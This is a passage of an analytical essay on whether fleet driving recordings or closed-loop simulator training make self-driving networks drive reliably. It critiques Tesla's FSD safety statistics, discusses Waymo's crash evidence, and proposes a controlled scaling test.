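The simulator has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving video. The much smaller driving model then drives in the simulator, with random errors added to its actions, and learns to match the action the simulator recommends at each step. This resembles having an expert correct the model in situations that its own actions led to. Most of the fleet's recordings are therefore used to train the simulator in how roads and traffic behave, and the driving model learns to drive from the simulator.

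A simulator can introduce spurious cues of its own. The company found that its driving models learned to exploit flaws in the redrawn images, which wouldn't exist on a real road. It predicts that this will stop as long as the simulator is larger than the driving model. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that models trained in learned simulators are sensitive to the simulator's errors and biases. A learned simulator could also get the causes backwards. Drivers brake when a light turns red, so the simulator might learn to turn the light red when the car brakes. A car that stopped for no reason would then appear to have been right to stop.

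Training in simulation doesn't guarantee a cure either. According to the release post, comma.ai has trained its released models on their own simulated driving since 2021. The openpilot model that Gao and colleagues saw slow to a halt was therefore presumably trained this way too, though they tested it in simulators it hadn't been trained in.

### Was imitation insufficient, or only incomplete?

The companies may have done this extra work because they tried imitation and found that it didn't produce good everyday driving. Or training on recordings may have already stopped the systems from relying on ordinary spurious cues, and the companies did the extra work to handle rare dangers and to satisfy regulators and the public.

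The validation layer fits the second explanation well, since a company that sends out cars without drivers would want an independent check even on an excellent planner. The 2022 experiments also showed that rewards helped most in the hardest scenes. *Tesla rolls out full self-driving v14.3 with 2026.2.9.6 software*, a summary of Tesla's April release on the fan site TeslaMagz, lists emergency vehicles and small animals at night among the targets of the reinforcement learning, but Tesla's own note mentions only "a wide variety of driving scenarios".

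But several of the companies' statements concern ordinary driving. Comma.ai wanted its cars to choose a sensible speed on an empty highway. Elluswamy's warning about training only on more human driving wasn't limited to rare dangers. In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke describes copying the expert as an incomplete objective that can lead to anything from undesirable behaviour to safety hazards. One of his examples is a simulated road user that stops too close to the vehicle ahead until further training on human preferences corrects it.

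So the companies probably found imitation insufficient for some everyday driving, but causal confusion may not have been the reason. Even without relying on a spurious cue, a car can drift out of its lane because it was never trained to recover, or stop too close because its training didn't penalise that enough.

### The comparison that would tell

To separate these explanations, a company could train the same network on increasing amounts of recorded driving, then give a copy of each version additional closed-loop training. It would test all of them on replayed scenes in which only a misleading cue, such as the car's own speed, had changed. These invented results show the number of wrong decisions in 100 such scenes:

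| Training | If recordings leave the cue in place | If enough recordings remove it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 hours of recordings | 40 | 40 |
| 100,000 hours of recordings | 35 | 3 |
| 100,000 hours, then closed-loop training | 5 | 3 |

Waymo, Tesla and comma.ai give no such results in their accounts of these systems. The nearest published experiment is *World Engine* (2026), which compares training on more recorded driving with reinforcement learning in simulation. The researchers trained versions of a network by imitation on between 12,000 and 103,000 short scenes from nuPlan. For the version trained on about 50,000 scenes, they found 5,340 scenes where its plans led to a crash or off the road, and rebuilt these as simulations with varied traffic.

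After practising in these simulations, the network completed 89% of a set of rare, difficult test scenes without colliding or leaving the road, up from 74%. This improvement was larger than the gain from doubling the recorded scenes. The researchers estimate that matching it with recordings alone would take about ten times as many scenes, but they give 14 times elsewhere in the paper. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the largest dataset they tested. Imitating the difficult recordings again, without practising in simulation, raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

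They also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, whose network had trained on 80,000 hours of recordings from more than 100 cities. This network failed in a much smaller share of scenes, which suggests that more data had removed many failures, although it was also a different network. Closed-loop training still reduced simulated collisions, by up to 45.5% when other vehicles cut in. In nearly 11,000 common scenes, it reduced collisions with moving objects by 13.2% and with stationary objects by 20%.

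*World Engine* leaves the question open because it counts failures without testing which cues the networks used. On nuPlan, the researchers also tried the extra training with only one size of dataset, so they couldn't tell whether it helps less as recordings accumulate. Their success rate is also a poor measure of inertia, because a test scene lasts 4 seconds and a car that stays where it is can pass. One version of the training raised the success rate to 87% but cut the score for progress from 47 to 32, so some of its apparent safety may have come from cars hardly moving.

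## How far the companies' evidence can be trusted

Waymo, NVIDIA and Li Auto have published studies in enough detail for outsiders to criticise their methods, while Tesla and Wayve have mostly published results. None of the five has shown, in a form that others can check, that more recorded driving makes a network rely less on spurious cues. The table compares the first three companies' scaling studies with the public claims of Tesla and Wayve.

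| | Tesla | Wayve | Waymo | NVIDIA | Li Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Rough total | Hours for one expansion | Described in detail | Described | Described |
| Method | Outlined in talks and release notes | Little on the current model | Published | Published | Published |
| Test scenes | Routes in six cities outlined | Some cities named | Described in general terms | Two highway stretches | 100 reconstructed scenes |
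| Definition of failure | Given for collisions, not for "critical interventions" | None | Given, without the threshold for progress | Leaving the drivable area | Five scores |
| Comparison in which only data changes | None | Partial | None | Yes | Apparently |
| Outside replication | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Wayve's entry is "partial" because the company gave the hours of American driving it added but never defined "performance". The NVIDIA and Li Auto studies do best on this point, but outsiders have only a description of the recordings, so they can't repeat the studies and could only try the same design on other data.

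Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of figures supporting its request for European approval of FSD, says that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in a months-long audit of Tesla's crash data. The audit checked whether FSD was driving in each crash, whether any crash appeared twice and whether the records matched the cars' own data. This makes the crash counts more credible, but the comparisons Tesla bases on them have other problems.

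### Miles between interventions

In January 2025, Musk praised figures from TeslaFSDTracker, a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, Fortune). By those figures, cars running version 13.2 went 724 miles between critical interventions on highways, compared with 85 miles for version 12.5. In cities, the distance rose from 21 miles to 40.

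The jump in the highway figure from 85 to 724 miles can't show what extra recordings contributed, because the software and hardware changed too. Tesla replaced hand-written highway code with a neural network only at the end of September 2024, so some builds of version 12.5 still used the old code. Version 13.2 also ran only on cars with the newest computer. In cities, where Tesla had switched to the network earlier, the distance only about doubled.

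Intervention rates also depend on the driver. Using the same software, a nervous driver might intervene four times in 100 miles and a trusting one only once. If owners grow more trusting, the distance between interventions increases even if the software stays the same.

These crowd-sourced figures are now mainly of historical interest. Hetzner noted at the time that Tesla had never released its internal results. Since then, the company's main public evidence has been collision rates.

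### From eight times safer to less than twice

Electrek reported in 2026 that Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, a rate about eight times as high.

The two figures count different events. For its own cars, Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. For the national average, it uses the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. If a van hits a car and only the car needs towing, both vehicles count towards the national figure, even if no airbag fired.

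Reuters examined this method in May 2026, in an investigation that The Telegraph India reprinted as *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Tesla executives had claimed that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the factor fell to about three, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. Even that comparison favours Tesla, because its cars are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have better safety features.

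Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla had also presented disputed figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

Tesla says the most direct comparison is with its own cars driven manually. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) reports that those with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had one major collision per 2.2 million miles. The factor of eight falls to 2.4 when measured against that figure.

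The roads also differ. Tesla gives North American collisions by type of road for January to October 2025. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or 0.507 per million, a rate 2.5 times as high. But highways, which have the fewest crashes per mile, made up 63% of FSD's miles and only 46% of the manual ones. If FSD had driven the manual drivers' mix of roads, with its own collision rate on each type, its overall rate per million miles would have been

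0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 = 0.262

The four terms cover highways, arterial roads, urban collector roads and local streets. The adjustment reduces FSD's advantage from 2.5 times to 1.9.

Some of the remaining advantage may come from when people choose to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that its results are not causal estimates. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which would leave some of the riskiest driving to humans. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group apparently includes older models.

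Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. For FSD to be more dangerous, these differences would have to outweigh its nearly twofold advantage. Supervised FSD may well reduce crashes, but Tesla's figures can't establish by how much.

### Failures that the figures leave out

Tesla's collision rate measures the software and its human supervisor together. Two former employees told Reuters they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings and the driver took over at the last second, according to The Telegraph India. If the driver prevents the crash, the collision rate doesn't change. It also wouldn't change if FSD followed a neighbouring car into a junction on red and the driver braked in time.

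Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes more crashes than counting only those in which FSD was still on at impact, but NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, as Senator Markey's office points out. Suppose a car drifts towards a barrier under FSD, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later. NHTSA's rule covers this crash, but Tesla would presumably count it as manual driving.

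Manual crashes far outnumber FSD crashes, so reclassifying a small share of them as FSD crashes could change the result considerably. If, hypothetically, 100 of the 12,668 manual crashes should have been counted as FSD crashes, and they were spread across road types like the other FSD crashes, the adjusted advantage would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5. Tesla could settle this by publishing the crash counts for both time limits.

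The most violent crashes may be missing from Tesla's data, because they can destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. This probably distorts the comparison with the national average more than the comparison with manually driven Teslas, whose equipment can fail in the same way.

Outsiders can't easily check individual crashes either. Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details from its reports to NHTSA, according to Senator Markey's office. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven or to have their public safety statistics independently verified.

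Critics' comparisons can be faulty too. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes of Tesla robotaxis in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver. Tesla estimated that figure from the national rate of major collisions and the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars. It also excludes impacts that change the car's speed by less than 8 km/h, and some of the 14 crashes may have been that light.

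### Prepared routes and test routes

A demonstration on a prepared route is weak evidence of what a network learned from a fleet. Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi at a film studio in October 2024. For weeks beforehand, staff drove prototypes there every night from 6 p.m. until dawn and filmed the exact routes, according to Electrek's report on the Reuters investigation. Workers then spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings. Tesla made similar preparations before its Austin service opened in June 2025, and the number of staff labelling data in Utah doubled to about 300 in six months.

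Tesla's tests in European cities are better evidence in this respect, because the company says it did not train FSD on the test routes. It chose six routes, in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen, because they had many difficult junctions, crossings and roundabouts. Each encounter with a feature such as a traffic light counted as a test, and the car failed if the trained safety driver on board had to take over.

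Tesla reports an overall pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. The detailed results contain 2,267 failures in about 233,000 tests. The 611 listed runs add up to roughly 22,900 km, so the car failed a test about once every 10 km. The number of takeovers may be lower, since one takeover could count as a failure at both a junction and its traffic light. The pass rate and the failure rate per kilometre are both correct, but the pass rate gives a poor idea of how often the driver had to take over on these deliberately difficult routes.

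The traffic-light tests come closest to a published measure of inertia. FSD failed 846 of 34,024 tests, or 2.5%. Tesla doesn't say in how many of these failures the car tried to leave on red and in how many it stayed at a green light. Its criteria also don't mention drivers who press the accelerator to get a hesitating car moving without switching FSD off, so such a car might pass. Tesla could make these results much more useful by breaking down the 846 failures by type.

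Tesla also reports that its engineering cars drove nearly a million miles on FSD in Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance. Ordinary drivers would have had about one collision over the same distance and mix of roads, with a one-in-three chance of none, based on the 2025 rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on European roads. The engineering drivers also had no collisions in almost two million miles of manual driving.

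Customer data from Europe are more informative. Thai (2026) reports Tesla's claim of 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving, based on 65 million km in five countries. At the 2025 manual rate, drivers would have about 47 collisions over that distance, so the claim implies only about nine with FSD. EVwire describes a later edition of Tesla's dashboard that covers about 70,000 European users up to 24 August 2026. As the mileage grows, chance will affect the comparison less, but drivers will still choose when to use FSD, which can skew the results.

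None of these figures isolates the effect of fleet data. FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, and major collisions per mile on urban collector roads fell by 43%. But Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024, so the fall could have come from changes to the network. On highways, the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance.

According to Electrek, Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data, up from the 6 billion he had indicated earlier. A scaling law for failures could support such a number, but Tesla hasn't published one.

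### What each speaker stands to gain

Tesla benefits directly from a reputation for safety. Its finance chief told investors that a car ten times safer on FSD would increase sales, and The Telegraph India says the promise of self-driving cars is central to the company's $1.6 trillion market value. Wayve sells driving software to carmakers, who want a system that works in many countries with little local data.

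Waymo argues that cameras are not enough, that a network going straight from images to steering is a "black box", and that improving a driver-assistance system is a "false summit" on the way to full autonomy. In each argument, Waymo criticizes something a rival sells. Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company has already paid for the driverless testing it calls irreplaceable.

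NVIDIA could benefit commercially from either result. Its finding that recorded driving alone stopped helping could help it sell simulation tools, and the opposite finding could have helped it sell the chips that companies use to train on ever larger datasets. Li Auto sells cars with driver assistance and had little to gain from reporting an unstable score for obeying traffic rules.

The critics have interests too. Electrek earns money from affiliate links to car-related products and has criticised Tesla's safety claims for years. Senators Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect more data, and alarming statistics help their case. The former Tesla employees saw only the clips managers assigned to them, and people whose job is to review failures may overestimate how common failures are. Academic researchers often present causal confusion as serious in the same paper that offers a remedy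 for it.

Much of the criticism of Tesla also comes from the same few sources. Electrek's article summarises the Reuters investigation, which quotes Koopman, and the senators' letter relies on both Reuters and Koopman. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Their main objections still hold, because readers can check them against Tesla's own description of its method.

### The companies' side and Waymo's record

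Companies have good reasons to keep recordings private. Street video shows faces, number plates and people's homes, and a large, well-chosen collection is valuable to competitors. Industry researchers have also published results that don't fully support the case for data, including NVIDIA's plateau, Li Auto's mixed scores and Waymo's 2018 conclusion that 30 million examples were not enough for imitation.

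Waymo can also point to a test that no paper supplies: more than 200 million miles driven without a human driver. On those miles, nobody at the wheel could step in before a failure showed. Real roads can also present situations that nobody thought to build into a simulation.

Outside reviewers trust Waymo's crash statistics more than Tesla's. Koopman calls the human benchmark behind Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes "much more nuanced", and Reuters described the company's method as comparatively rigorous. Waymo's researchers have published crash comparisons in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has analysed insurance claims with Waymo. The crash comparisons and the claims analysis both reported lower injury rates for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

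This is good evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than human drivers would on similar roads. However, Waymo employees helped write these studies, and peer reviewers normally judge a study's method without checking the mileage data. Senator Markey's office cites a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper that questions this conclusion, headlined "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers".

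Even a perfect crash count would not show which cues Waymo's planner uses, because the validation layer can keep bad plans from causing crashes, and needless waits seldom cause them. The senators asked NHTSA to require reports of sudden or unplanned stops as well, which could at least show how often cars stall.

### A test that would persuade a sceptic

A company could run a convincing test without releasing its recordings. It would train one network design on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of driving, with the same mix of roads in each set. It would use the same network size, number of training steps, rules for selecting clips and formula for choosing a path each time. Waymo instead tuned that formula separately for each network. The company would also train each version several times from different random starting points, since Codevilla and colleagues found that the starting point alone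 can change how a network drives.

A university or vehicle authority would hold the test scenes. The company would hand over the finished networks without seeing the scenes, because engineers who had seen them could collect similar clips. RDW's part in Tesla's audit suggests that an authority can work with a company's private data.

One group of scenes would measure failures to start. The car waits at a red light, the light turns green, and the road ahead is clear. The network fails if it doesn't plan to move within, say, three seconds. The group would also include scenes where the light stays red, because otherwise a network that always left after a short wait would get a perfect score. Rerunning each failed scene with the car already rolling would help distinguish inertia from a misread light.

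For the second measurement, the company would plant a false cue in the training recordings, much as de Haan and colleagues did with a number on the screen. It could add a small grey square to the corner of the image in 95% of frames where the driver brakes and 5% of the others. The testers would then show the square on a clear road and remove it when a pedestrian steps out. Braking for the square would be an obvious mistake, because the square has nothing to do with traffic. The square would predict braking equally well in all three training sets, so a network that relied on it less after more training would have learned to use the real causes better.

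An artificial square may be easier or harder to ignore than a natural cue, so the testers would also need scenes in which a neighbouring car leaves while the light is still red. They would need about 2,300 scenes of each kind per network to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level.

Before training began, the testers would publish the design and the failure rates that would count as success. Afterwards they would publish the results, whatever they were. If failures to start and responses to false cues both fell close to zero as the hours of recorded driving increased, a sceptic would have good reason to accept that such data can remove these faults. If open-loop error kept falling while those two rates stayed level, supporters of fleet data would have to explain why.
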